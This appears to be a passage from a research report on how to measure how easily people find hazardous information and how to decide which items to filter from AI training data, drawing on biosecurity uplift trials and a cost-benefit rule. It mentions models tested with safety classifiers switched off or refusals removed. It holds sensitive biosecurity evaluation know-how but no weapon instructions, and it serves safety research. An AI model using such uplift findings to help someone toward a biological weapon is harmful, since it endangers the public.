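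Unfortunately, computers count exact copies most easily. A common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of words and divides the number of runs that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Using runs of three words, "the mainspring is nineteen millimetres wide" and "the mainspring is nineteen millimetres across" share three of five runs, so their similarity is 0.6. "Fit a 19 mm spring" has a similarity of 0 with both, although it gives the same fact. For a whole web crawl, developers estimate these ratios from short numerical fingerprints instead of comparing every pair of texts. To count the pages that give a fact, a developer needs a language model or a person to check whether each candidate page contains the answer in the marking key.

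The US government once tried to judge how available bomb-making information was across all sources. After two large bombings in the 1990s, the Senate voted to ban teaching or distributing bomb-making instructions with the intent or knowledge that someone would use them for a crime. The House and Senate dropped the ban from the final bill in 1996 and ordered a study instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), Congress asked how much instructional material the public could get in any medium (including print, electronic text and film), how much terrorists had used it, and how likely they were to use it in future. Congress also asked questions about the law. An interdepartmental committee carried out the study, which became the Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997).

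The committee assessed each subject across different media, so it did not judge availability from any single document. It concluded that "anyone interested" could "easily obtain" detailed instructions from reference books, underground publishers and the internet, but it did not specify a searcher, time limit or success rate. A list of sources shows that material is published. Government investigators who know what they are looking for will also compile a longer list than most people could.

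The department also looked at criminal cases and found circumstantial evidence that some defendants had relied on published instructions. Such cases come closer to measuring F, because real people had searched and acted on what they found. But case files don't record the people who searched and found nothing, so they can show that success is possible but not how common it is.

### Copies and what a model learns

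The number of copies also affects how well a model learns a fact. The best-known early evidence comes from Kandpal and colleagues (2022), who searched training collections for documents that mentioned the people, places or things in both a question and its answer in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. Models answered correctly more often when they had seen more such documents, and the team reports both causal and correlational evidence for this. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the team estimated that models would need to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Models depended less on their training when they were given retrieved documents.

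Later experiments count the fact itself more directly. *NanoKnow* (2026) traces questions from two standard sets to the documents that answer them in a public training collection. It sorts the questions into four groups by number of verified documents, from "rare" (1 to 5) to "high" (more than 50). Without access to documents, a small open model was more than twice as accurate on the high group as on the rare one. Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the model received supporting text, so repetition may help a model both remember a passage and use it.

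*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers invented facts, inserted them into training text at different rates and trained models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 copies to 20 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Studies of natural text report slower learning, but the paper suggests that they may overcount exposures to a fact, because a page can mention a clock, for example, without giving the width of its spring. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents a set of tools for tracing facts through training, lists three measures that researchers have used as stand-ins for the frequency of a fact: the number of relevant documents, how often two terms appear together, and how often a particular sequence of words appears.

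Even with a perfect count, there is no fixed number of copies at which a model can recall something. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that a model may answer correctly at one moment in training and wrongly later, so the paper measures how recall changes with the number of times the model encounters the information.

The size of the model matters as well. Across four families of models, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and topic frequency:

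recall = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × log(model size) + g × log(topic frequency)

The constants a, b and g come from fitting the curve to data. If b and g were equal, a model ten times larger would recall a topic as well as the smaller model recalls one that appears ten times as often. If a developer exempts facts with fewer than 50 copies from the filter because a small model did not learn them, the full-sized model may still learn many of them.

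Copies therefore raise both the chance that people find a fact unaided and the chance that a model recalls it. Let R be the probability that the trained model recalls the fact. Suppose a person with the trained model succeeds if the search works or the model recalls the fact, these events are independent, and a filtered model gives no help. Then T is 1 − (1 − F)(1 − R), U is F, and the difference is R × (1 − F). The values of F and R below are invented.

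| Copies | F, person alone | R, model recalls | T − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 points |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 30 points |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 points |

Training on the fact with 5,000 copies adds little because people find it anyway, and training on the fact with one copy adds little because the model hardly learns it. The filter is most useful for the fact in between. But if a larger model recalled the single-copy fact 30 percent of the time, T − U would rise from 2 to 28.5 points, and the rarest facts could be among the most worthwhile to remove.

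Many developers delete duplicates before training. An estimate of F should use the number of copies before deletion, because people search the web, where the duplicates remain, and an estimate of R should use the number after deletion.

How often a subject appears in training data also seems to affect what a model can learn about it later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports experiments that continued training existing models on updated facts. The subject's frequency in the original training was the strongest predictor of whether a model acquired or kept the new knowledge. Models learned facts about common subjects but soon lost them, and showed little sign of learning facts about rare ones. If this holds for hazardous subjects, relearning a removed fact may be harder when the model has seen little else on the subject. However, the experiments did not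 test filtered models.

### Pages that disappear and searches that change

Two teams that count copies in the same saved crawl with the same program should get the same number. This is an advantage over timed searches and expert panels, but the live web may no longer match the crawl.

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* measures how many archived web pages are no longer online. Researchers sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, taking about 90,000 from each year from 2013 to 2023. By October 2023, 25 percent of the pages were gone. This included 16 percent that were missing from sites that still worked and 9 percent whose entire site had stopped working. Of the pages from 2013, 38 percent were gone.

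These figures are conservative, because Pew counted a page as lost only if it returned one of nine error codes that definitely mean it no longer exists. A page that still opened counted as available even if its content had changed, so the museum's service sheet would not count as lost if a notice about opening hours replaced it at the same URL.

Pages seem to disappear faster in the first few years. Pages from 2013 disappeared at an average of about 5 percent a year, but around a fifth of those from 2021 had gone within two years, or about 11 percent a year. A developer who waits five years to recheck findability may therefore miss much of the change.

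Developers also often train models on Common Crawl, so a model may have learned from pages that are no longer online. Every page that Pew counted as lost is still in that archive. If a fact appeared only on such a page, U falls when the page goes offline, but T may hardly change, because the model keeps what it learned. A rule that exempts text because the crawl shows it was public would treat the fact as findable long after most people had lost access to it. Additional copies keep the fact findable only if they are on different websites, since copies on one site disappear together when it closes.

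Pages that disappear can also come back. Pew followed nearly five million posts on Twitter, now X, for up to three months in 2023. By the end, 18 percent were no longer public, but 6 percent of all the posts had disappeared and then reappeared, for example because an account had gone private for a while. A single check can therefore miss a page that will return or count one that will soon disappear.

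Signals taken from search results also depend on the search system. In February and March 2019, researchers repeated identical queries on 28 academic search systems. All but two, Google Scholar and WorldWideScience, returned the same results each time. Google Scholar sometimes returned the same results twice and then different ones on the third attempt, and new papers could not explain the change. Only 17 of the 28 systems handled the operators AND, OR and NOT without errors, and some of the others advertised the feature in their help pages. Search systems have changed since 2019, but a developer can rerun these checks on current versions in an afternoon.

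Search results depended more on the subscription than on the searcher's location. Changing the internet address made no difference on most systems, but logging in through a different university sometimes changed the results, even for a database of the same name, because one library had paid for records back to 1996 and another only back to 2010. A developer who reports that a paper appears in a database should therefore record the subscription used, the query and the date.

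## Internet-only control arms in human uplift studies

Some of the largest tests of what people can find and do with the web come from experiments designed for another purpose.

In a human uplift study, researchers give the same task to two groups: a treatment arm that may use an AI model and the internet, and a control arm that may use only the internet. Most studies assign people at random, so apart from access to the model, the groups differ only by chance. The difference between the two groups' scores estimates the model's uplift.

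Reports of these studies concentrate on that difference and treat the control score as a baseline. But the control arm is also a search, with its own searcher profile, tools and time budget. Suppose that 30 beginners try to replace a mantel clock's mainspring using only the web, and 12 succeed. Those 12 must have known the spring's size and how to fit it, whether from a website, prior knowledge or trial and error. The 18 failures are less informative, because some of those people may have found the right size and then broken the spring.

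In symbols,

control score = F × P(completes the task, given the information)

where F is the findability of the whole bundle of information that the task needs. The second factor is at most 1, so F is at least as high as the control score. In the example F is at least 40 percent, allowing for sampling error, and it could be anything up to 100 percent.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. This is the trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked people to forecast. Hong and colleagues report that it recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the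 safety classifiers switched off.

Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff taught safety and stated the goal of each task, but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The organisers used only materials that don't cause disease.

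| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (preliminary) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | +4.2 points |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | +13.6 points |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | −2.8 points |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | +6.3 points |
| Measuring an RNA sample | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | +3.8 points |
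| Cell culture, cloning and virus together | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 points |

Most of these counts are derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. The last row, the main result, shows no sign that the models helped people complete the whole sequence. None of the differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest (p = 0.059), and its difference is significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

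The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues chose its size to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, but far fewer people succeeded than they had planned for. They calculate that, with the control arm at 6.6 percent, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have taken the rate to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have taken it to about 17 percent. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

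In an account published by METR, a group that tests AI models, an organiser of the trial lists the control arm among its main contributions. Experts had disagreed about what novices could do, and the trial helped establish a baseline. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### What the controls managed without AI

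In the control arm, 55 percent succeeded at cell culture, with a 95 percent interval from 44 to 66 percent. The information behind the task therefore has a findability of roughly 55 percent or more for people like these with about 150 hours. Training a model on that information could add at most about 45 percentage points, by the ceiling given earlier. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Those videos would still be available if written descriptions of cell culture were removed from a training set.

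The 6.6 percent for the three core tasks together is a much weaker guide, because it only narrows F for all three to between about 7 and 100 percent.

Much of the success came from the same few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting the virus task, so the nine controls who produced the virus had completed two of the three core tasks. Five of those nine also completed the cloning task, compared with nine of the other 67 controls. If the two skills had been unrelated, only one or two people would have completed all three tasks. A developer who multiplied the three separate success rates would get about 1.2 percent, when the true figure was 6.6 percent. Multiplying average values of F for a bundle of facts can cause the same error. Someone who is good at finding one fact is probably good at finding the others, so the bundle would look harder to assemble than it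 is.

The control scores also depend on who is searching and how much time they have. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and most studied science or engineering. The controls averaged 115.5 on a reasoning test with a population average of 100. Among them, each additional standard deviation (15 points) was associated with nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. A group closer to the population average would probably have done worse.

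Limited time also contributed to the low score on the RNA task, which opened only in the 23rd session. Participants had 17 sessions for it, and many were still working on other tasks during that time. Attendance made a smaller difference. Of the 64 controls who attended nearly every session, five (7.8 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of all controls.

### Why the uplift ratio fails near zero

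Researchers often summarise an uplift study with a ratio:

uplift ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

The ratio of the treatment score to the control score is easy to understand, but it leaves out the absolute size of the effect. A rise from 1 to 4 percent and a rise from 20 to 80 percent both give a ratio of 4. The ratio is also very sensitive to chance when the control score is close to zero. The table shows this by keeping the Active Site treatment result at 4 of 77 and changing only the number of control participants who succeeded.

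| Successful controls, of 76 | Uplift ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the real result) | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| 2 | 1.97 | +2.6 points |
| 1 | 3.95 | +3.9 points |
| 0 | undefined | +5.2 points |

If four of the five successful controls had failed, the success rate with models would have been nearly four times the control rate, but the difference between the two rates would have changed by only about five percentage points. Hong and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

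A filter decision depends on the difference between the treatment and control scores rather than their ratio, because T − U, the gain from training a model on an item, is a difference between two probabilities. If the treatment group scores four times as high as the control group, that means three more successes per hundred attempts when the control score is 1 percent, and sixty more when it is 20 percent. For a rare but very severe harm, three more per hundred may still be too many, and a developer can judge that only if the study reports both scores.

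### Answering questions on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found much larger effects on tasks that people could complete at a computer. The study used eight sets of biology problems and two groups of novices. Ten people, mostly without a science background, answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the web. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience mostly did one long task each, either with AI models or with only the web. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

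| Problem set | Time limit | Novices, internet only | Novices, internet and AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | not tested |
| Long design task, key paper supplied | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | not tested |

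Zhang and colleagues summarise their study by saying that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is about 3.4 times as high. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 5 percent corresponds to odds of 5 to 95. Odds ratios are close to ratios of probabilities when both probabilities are small, but the two differ more as the probabilities rise. For a rise from 20 to 50 percent, the ratio of probabilities is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 4.

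The control scores are so low that any ratio is unstable. The Virology Capabilities Test had 60 questions, with two people assigned to each. If one of the two worked without AI, a score of 5.1 percent represents about three right answers. The ratio for that test is 5.4, but it would have been about 8 with two right answers and about 4 with four. On another coding task, everyone in both conditions scored zero, so the ratio is undefined.

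Some of those three answers may have been lucky guesses. A question on that test counts as correct only if the person selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random among five statements would succeed about once in 32 attempts. This strict marking also ignores partial success, since a person who found four of the five facts scores the same as one who found none. So Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and the AI users did better on that measure too.

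The experts' scores show that the result depends heavily on who is searching. The experts could use the web but not AI models or colleagues, and they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, compared with up to 90 for the novices. They still scored about four times as high as the novices on the virology questions and three times as high on the pathogen questions. Some of the experts will have known the answers already. Even so, the novices' score of 5 percent doesn't mean that nobody with web access could answer the questions in half an hour.

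The novices recorded their best guess every 30 minutes. Control scores stayed largely flat from one checkpoint to the next, which suggests that people were stuck. Participants could stop if they had made no progress since the last checkpoint, so some may have quit before they would have succeeded.

Many controls didn't know they were stuck. When controls said they were 100 percent confident in an answer, they scored about 35 percent on average. They had failed at checking the answer, the last of the four steps of a search, and a study that recorded only whether people found something would have counted those failures as successes. People with AI were also overconfident, but somewhat less so, scoring about 45 percent at the same stated confidence.

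This study and the Active Site trial tested models of about the same age and got very different results, probably in large part because one asked participants to write answers and the other asked them to do lab work. A filter removes text, so tests of written answers are closer to what it directly changes. But developers filter to prevent real-world harm, and an attacker who can answer more questions may still fail in the lab.

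### When participants receive the key paper

One of the eight problem sets, the long design task, comes close to separating finding information from using it. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper the task was based on and up to two hours to study it. This was the only set on which the AI users did not do better than the controls. They scored 53.4 percent and the controls 58.2 percent, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that because participants already had the paper, the task tested how well they could interpret it instead of whether they could find it, which removed much of the help a model could give.

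The explanation is plausible, and it fits the results of O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, in which filtered language models did almost as well as an unfiltered one when given the right abstract. However, the evidence is limited. Only 15 people did the task, and as a group they had more scientific and programming experience than the people who answered the written questions. The instructions for the final part also left out a required section, so the team marked that part on seven criteria instead of ten. Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the study can't show how much the paper helped.

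A trial could measure this directly by also randomising who receives the document. In a hypothetical example, clock owners who have to identify the right mainspring are randomly split into four groups. One group gets the maker's service sheet at the start, one gets an AI model, one gets both, and one gets neither.

| | Must search for the sheet | Receives the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Web only | 10% | 50% |
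| Web and AI model | 55% | 60% |

The model adds 45 points for people who have to search but only 10 for people who already have the sheet. Most of its help therefore replaces the search, and filtering the sheet out of the training data might remove much of that help, provided the model could not find the sheet online. Now suppose people with the sheet and no model succeed only 15 percent of the time, because they can't interpret the gauge number. The model would then add 45 points in both columns, mostly by explaining the sheet. Filtering it out would do little to stop a model from explaining it to someone who has a copy.

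The design needs twice as many groups, and for a hazardous subject it would require giving participants the very document the researchers are worried about. Using harmless proxy items avoids the second problem.

### Earlier and smaller studies

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a version that answered without refusing. OpenAI asked everyone to complete five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists then scored each answer out of 10 without knowing which group it came from.

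Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the others, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only two of the 100 participants failed to finish in time, and the typical participant took about three hours.

The query histories were more informative about the web itself, indicating that participants could find relevant published material more easily than OpenAI had expected. Yet on four of the five tasks, very few people in any group scored 9 or 10, so finding documents was apparently easier than turning them into a complete answer.

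The marking may also have made the internet-only group look less successful than it was. OpenAI notes that people using the web don't always write down every relevant detail they find, whereas a language model produces long answers that include many of them. Markers can't give credit for details that people found but didn't record. Someone who missed an early step could also earn no accuracy points for the later steps in that part of a task. This is a sensible way to mark a procedure, since a missing first step can ruin everything after it, but it discards evidence about which later facts people had found.

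RAND, an American research institute, also published a comparison in 2024. As OpenAI describes it, RAND tested teams instead of individuals and gave them much more time. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not increase people's access to information. OpenAI suggests that it may have seen a small gain because it had a larger sample, scored answers differently and used a model that did not refuse requests.

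Earlier laboratory studies are mostly too small to give a usable control score. Hong and colleagues describe them as either very short or pilots with at most ten people, and include a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory among them. Zhang and colleagues report that previous uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. If ten people are split evenly and all five in the control arm fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent (the one-sided 95 percent bound). Such a pilot can show that the instructions are confusing or that a task takes too long, but not that the web offers little help.

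### Keeping AI out of the control arm

A control arm measures how easily information can be found without AI only if its participants don't use AI. This has become hard to ensure because ordinary search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. The three largest studies with published details used different methods to keep participants from using AI.

| Study | How it kept AI out | How it checked | Known leaks |
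|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Disqualification for any use of generative AI, including in search engines | Supervisors watched the biologists' screens | None reported |
| Hong and colleagues, 2025 trial | Network and device firewalls blocked chatbots and AI summaries | Activity logs and an exit survey | 4 of 76 admitted some use, and 7 gave no answer |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Participants used a search engine's "Web" tab, which omits AI summaries | Logs of the study's own AI platform | Use of other AI services possible; some test questions were online |

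Firewalls are the strongest of these measures because they don't depend on participants remembering to use the right tab. But they work only on the study's devices. Active Site's participants went home after four hours, and the organisers could only forbid them to study or consult a chatbot at home. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out AI use outside their platform, though they argue that participants had little reason to cheat because they were paid hourly, with no bonus for correct answers.

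A simple calculation shows how much a leak matters. Let L be the share of controls who secretly use AI and benefit from it as much as the treatment arm does. The measured difference is then

measured uplift = (1 − L) × true uplift

In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 69 controls who answered the survey admitted using AI, so L is about 0.06. Correcting for that would raise the cell-culture difference from 13.6 points to 14.4. If the seven controls who didn't answer had all used AI too, L would be 0.14 and the difference about 16. The four said they had used AI in at most a quarter of sessions, so both corrections are probably too large. Excluding the four did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions.

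Leaks through the web are harder to correct. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found full questions from two of the public tests online. The team stopped collecting data early on one test. On the other, where participants had found only a few questions, the team continued and asked them not to look at the answers. Anyone who did look would have raised the control score without showing that the underlying information was easy to find. Researchers can avoid this by writing their own questions and searching for them online before the study starts.

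Some people in the treatment arm also ignore the model. OpenAI found that a small but significant fraction of participants given GPT-4 either never consulted it or relied on it exclusively. In the Active Site trial, participants' use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Non-use lowers the measured uplift, as a leak does, but it doesn't change the control score and so doesn't affect the estimate of F.

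### Which baseline to use

Even if a ban is perfectly enforced, it is unclear what the control arm measures, because few people now search without AI-written summaries. Researchers can choose among at least three baselines. The figures below are again invented and describe the rare clock's mainspring. People using a new model that has learned the service sheet reach 60 percent.

| Control arm may use | Control score | Apparent uplift of the new model |
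|---|---|---|
| The web without AI | 10% | 50 points |
| The web with AI search | 25% | 35 points |
| The web and models already released | 55% | 5 points |

A control arm with web access but no AI gives the cleanest estimate of F. It excludes help from models trained on the same sheet, and researchers can compare its results with studies from before AI search existed. But it overstates how much the new model helps someone who would otherwise have used a different model.

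Allowing AI search is more realistic, but it puts a language model in the control arm, and the researchers usually don't know what that model was trained on. If the model has learned the service sheet, the control score includes the effect the filter is supposed to prevent. The score will also change whenever the search company updates its model, so nobody can repeat the study exactly.

Comparing a new model with released ones shows a developer, just before publication, whether the release would make anything easier than it is today. This comparison is most justified when the released models have open weights, because nobody can recall them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam, Reflection's open-weight model, as competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2. If a trial compared Beam only with the web, the measured uplift would include any help that people could already get from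 those models.

The argument against this baseline is that every developer can use it at once. Suppose two companies have each trained a model on the service sheet. Each can truthfully say that removing the sheet from its own training data would lower people's success rate by only about five percentage points, because people would switch to the other model. If both removed it, the success rate would fall from 60 percent to 25 percent. Comparing each model only with its rivals can therefore justify leaving the sheet in both. Closed models are also an unreliable baseline because their developers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the models, after which the newer model may add far more than the trial found.

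Counterfactual availability, as defined earlier, includes other developers' models among the routes a person could use. A decision about a single model has to take them into account, but a developer should also report the score without them, so that readers can see how much of the availability depends on choices other companies might reverse. METR points out that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the organisers have recruited people. A separate control arm is more expensive because it needs its own participants. Active Site planned for about 75 participants per arm and still had too few.

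None of the three baselines measures U directly, but the web-only arm gives an upper limit on a filter's effect. If a filtered model doesn't hinder anyone, U is at least F, so T − U can't exceed the uplift over the web alone. In the Active Site trial, the upper end of the interval for that uplift was 6.9 points on the core sequence. Filtering the training data of the models tested would probably have reduced novices' success at the whole sequence by no more than that amount. This limit applies to models from mid-2025 and novices with eight weeks, and the reduction could be larger with a better model or a more practised user.

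### Separating missing information from missing skill

The main weakness of control arms for writing filter criteria is that they measure success on whole tasks, while each criterion concerns a particular piece of information. Most tasks require many pieces of information and the skill to use them. A developer who treated the 6.6 percent from the Active Site trial as the findability of every fact in the sequence would classify many facts as obscure even though most of the controls may have found them in the first week.

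Records that researchers already keep could narrow this down. Active Site logged searches, time on websites, laboratory notebooks and requests for materials. Hong and colleagues also divided each main task into steps, such as starting it, requesting any materials, requesting the correct ones and producing a result. Requesting the correct materials is almost entirely a test of information, because choosing items from a list takes no manual skill. On the cloning task, people with AI sent their first request sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. Hong and colleagues attribute the similar rates to the models often giving wrong answers about what to use.

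To get findability from such logs, researchers would start with the marking key for each piece of information. They would then record when each control first opened a page that contained it, first wrote it down correctly and first acted on it. Suppose that 60 beginners try to repair the mantel clock without AI:

| Stage | People who reached it |
|---|---|
| Opened a page giving the spring's width | 48 of 60 |
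| Wrote down the correct width | 33 of 60 |
| Ordered the right spring | 27 of 60 |
| Repaired the clock | 6 of 60 |

The task score is 10 percent, but the findability of the width is about 55 percent. Before the repair itself, more people fail between opening the page and writing down the width than at any other step, so the obstacle there is recognising or understanding the answer. A filtered model that can read a web page might remove that obstacle. The 21 people who ordered the right spring and still failed lacked skill or some other piece of information, so deleting the width from a training set would not have affected them.

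Logs are less reliable for the later stages of a task. In the Active Site trial, only the 42 controls who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt the virus task. Nine completed it, which is 21 percent of those who could try and 12 percent of the whole arm. The first rate is for a group that had already proved more capable than average, and the second includes as failures 34 people who may never have had a reason to look for the information. At the end of the trial, researchers could instead ask every control to spend an hour searching for one fact from each stage, including stages they never reached.

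A log also can't show whether people read the pages they opened or learned the method from a video they left playing. Asking short questions during the trial, as Zhang and colleagues did when they collected best guesses every half hour, would show what people believed at each point.

Logs from a study of a hazardous subject need as much protection as the reading list from the Nth Country Experiment. Running the study also spreads information among its participants, which is partly why OpenAI limited its sample. OpenAI also based each of the five tasks on a different process and agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable whole. Researchers could publish the success rate for each coded item without revealing the item itself.

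## From a findability estimate to a filter rule

A developer that has measured how easily people can find each item on its list still has to decide which items to remove. People disagree about whether being easy to find should count in favour of keeping an item.

### The dispute over public material

Supporters of exempting easily found information argue that a filter can do little about what people already have. If 90 percent of searchers find an item without the model, training the model on it can raise that share by at most ten percentage points. Removing the item may remove a lot of useful text, since easily found facts tend to appear on many pages, often because students, doctors or engineers need them. Filters also delete text they were not meant to catch. O'Brien and colleagues reprint some of the documents their filters removed, including a review of whether infections contribute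 to Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients and a news report on oil prices during the pandemic. A developer that exempts whatever anyone can look up can use a narrower filter that focuses on the items where filtering makes a difference.

California's SB 53 puts a version of this argument into law. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and defines the "catastrophic risks" that those frameworks must address. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists an exception to that definition for information that a model outputs if it is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from another source. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, that source can't be a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't excuse its model's output by pointing to a rival's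 model. The exception covers what models output rather than what developers train them on, but a developer could reasonably ask why it should delete text that the law would let its model repeat.

Opponents of an exemption reply that many people who find a page can't use it. A model can explain the gauge number on the mantel clock's service sheet, combine it with the conversion table and tell the owner that one of the forum posts is wrong. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets its threshold for CBRN weapons at "expert-level, interactive instruction" that gives people material uplift beyond public research and tools such as internet search. A model could cross that threshold even if every fact it taught were public.

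They also argue that ten percentage points matter when the harm is severe enough, and that a model keeps what it learned from a page even if the page disappears. A web search leaves a record with the search company, but someone can question an open-weight model privately on their own computer. Nearly everything in a web crawl has been published, so a filter that exempted public material without saying how easy it must be to find would remove almost nothing.

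Much of the disagreement is about what a filtered model can still do. Judging by the open-book test, a model trained without the service sheet can probably still explain it to an owner who has a copy. Removing the sheet matters more if the owner doesn't know that it exists or that they also need a conversion table, because they won't know to paste them in. It may also matter if the owner pastes in the wrong forum post, since a model that never learned the right width may not notice the error. The need for an explanation is therefore a weak reason to remove easily found material, and a model's ability to combine and correct information is a better one.

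### A rule with a worked example

A developer can weigh these arguments with a simple rule:

remove the item if H × (T − U) > C

H is the hazard, meaning the harm that would result if everyone who tried to use the item succeeded. T is the probability of success, as defined earlier, with a model trained on the item, and U is that probability with an otherwise identical model that was not trained on it. C is the value lost by filtering out the item, in the same units as H.

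This example uses an item with a hazard of 100 and a T of 0.95, and assumes that a filtered model gives no help, so U equals the findability F. Twelve people search for the item and seven succeed, which puts F between 0.32 and 0.81 with 95 percent confidence. The table shows the benefit of removing the item, before and after subtracting a loss of 10 or 30.

| Findability | Benefit of removal | Net benefit if the cost is 10 | Net benefit if the cost is 30 |
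|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (lower limit) | 63 | +53 | +33 |
| 0.58 (observed share) | 37 | +27 | +7 |
| 0.81 (upper limit) | 14 | +4 | −16 |

If the loss from removing the item is 10, removal is worthwhile throughout the interval, so twelve searchers are enough to settle the decision. If the loss is 30, the decision depends on where F lies in the interval, so more searchers are needed.

Solving the rule for U gives the break-even point:

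U* = T − C/H

The developer should remove the item if U is below the break-even point, which is 0.85 for a cost of 10 and 0.65 for a cost of 30. The developer needs only enough evidence to tell whether F is above or below that point, not a precise estimate of F. If 58 percent of searchers continued to succeed, about 200 searchers would be needed to bring the upper limit below 0.65.

A developer with a training run to start may not have time for 200 searches, but it can compare the possible mistakes. Removing the item loses 16 units if F is really 0.81, while keeping it loses 33 if F is really 0.32. Removal is also better by 7 units at the observed share, so it is the better choice even though the evidence is inconclusive.

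### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the filter removes every copy of the item. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98 percent of the target documents in a labelled test set. If a filter catches each copy of a fact with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it catches all of 50 copies only 36 percent of the time. With 5,000 copies, about 100 would survive, which could be enough for a large model to learn the fact. Copies in other languages may be harder to catch, since O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text. If the surviving copies preserve half of the training's effect, the benefit in the example falls to between 7 and 32 units. Results from twelve searchers would then no longer settle the decision, even at a cost of 10.

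The example also sets U equal to F, although a filtered model with web access may help people search. If this raised U to 0.80, the benefit would be 15 units. Removal would still be worthwhile if its downside were 10 units, but clearly not if it were 30. T is also uncertain, because the developer has to choose the filter before it has a trained model to test. It can use the value from its previous model, but if the true T were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the benefit would range from 4 to 53 units.

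C has to include the harmless text that the filter deletes by mistake. On the same test set, 44 percent of the documents the blocklist flagged were on target, so there were about 1.3 mistaken deletions for each correct one. The proportion of mistakes could be quite different on real web pages, because the test set's mix of documents may not match the web's.

The hardest assumption to defend is that a developer can measure harm to the public and lost scientific knowledge in the same units. But the rule depends only on their ratio, which makes the assumption easier to discuss. A ratio C/H of 0.3 means that the developer would accept up to 30 more successes per hundred attempts to keep the item. Many people would accept that for clock repair, but few would for a weapon capable of killing thousands. If the hazard H is 1,000 and the cost C is 30, the ratio is 0.03, and the rule would remove even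 an item that 90 percent of people can find, because the benefit of removing it would be 50, which is more than the cost.

### Bundles

Applying the rule to one item at a time can understate the benefit of removing a bundle. Take the earlier repair that needs five facts, each with a findability of 0.8. If T is 0.95 and the hazard is 100, the benefit of removing one fact appears to be 15 units, so a developer who would lose 20 units by removing it would exempt all five. But if the five searches are independent, only 33 percent of people find every fact. If people using a model trained on the bundle complete it 95 percent of the time, training raises the completion rate by 62 percentage points.

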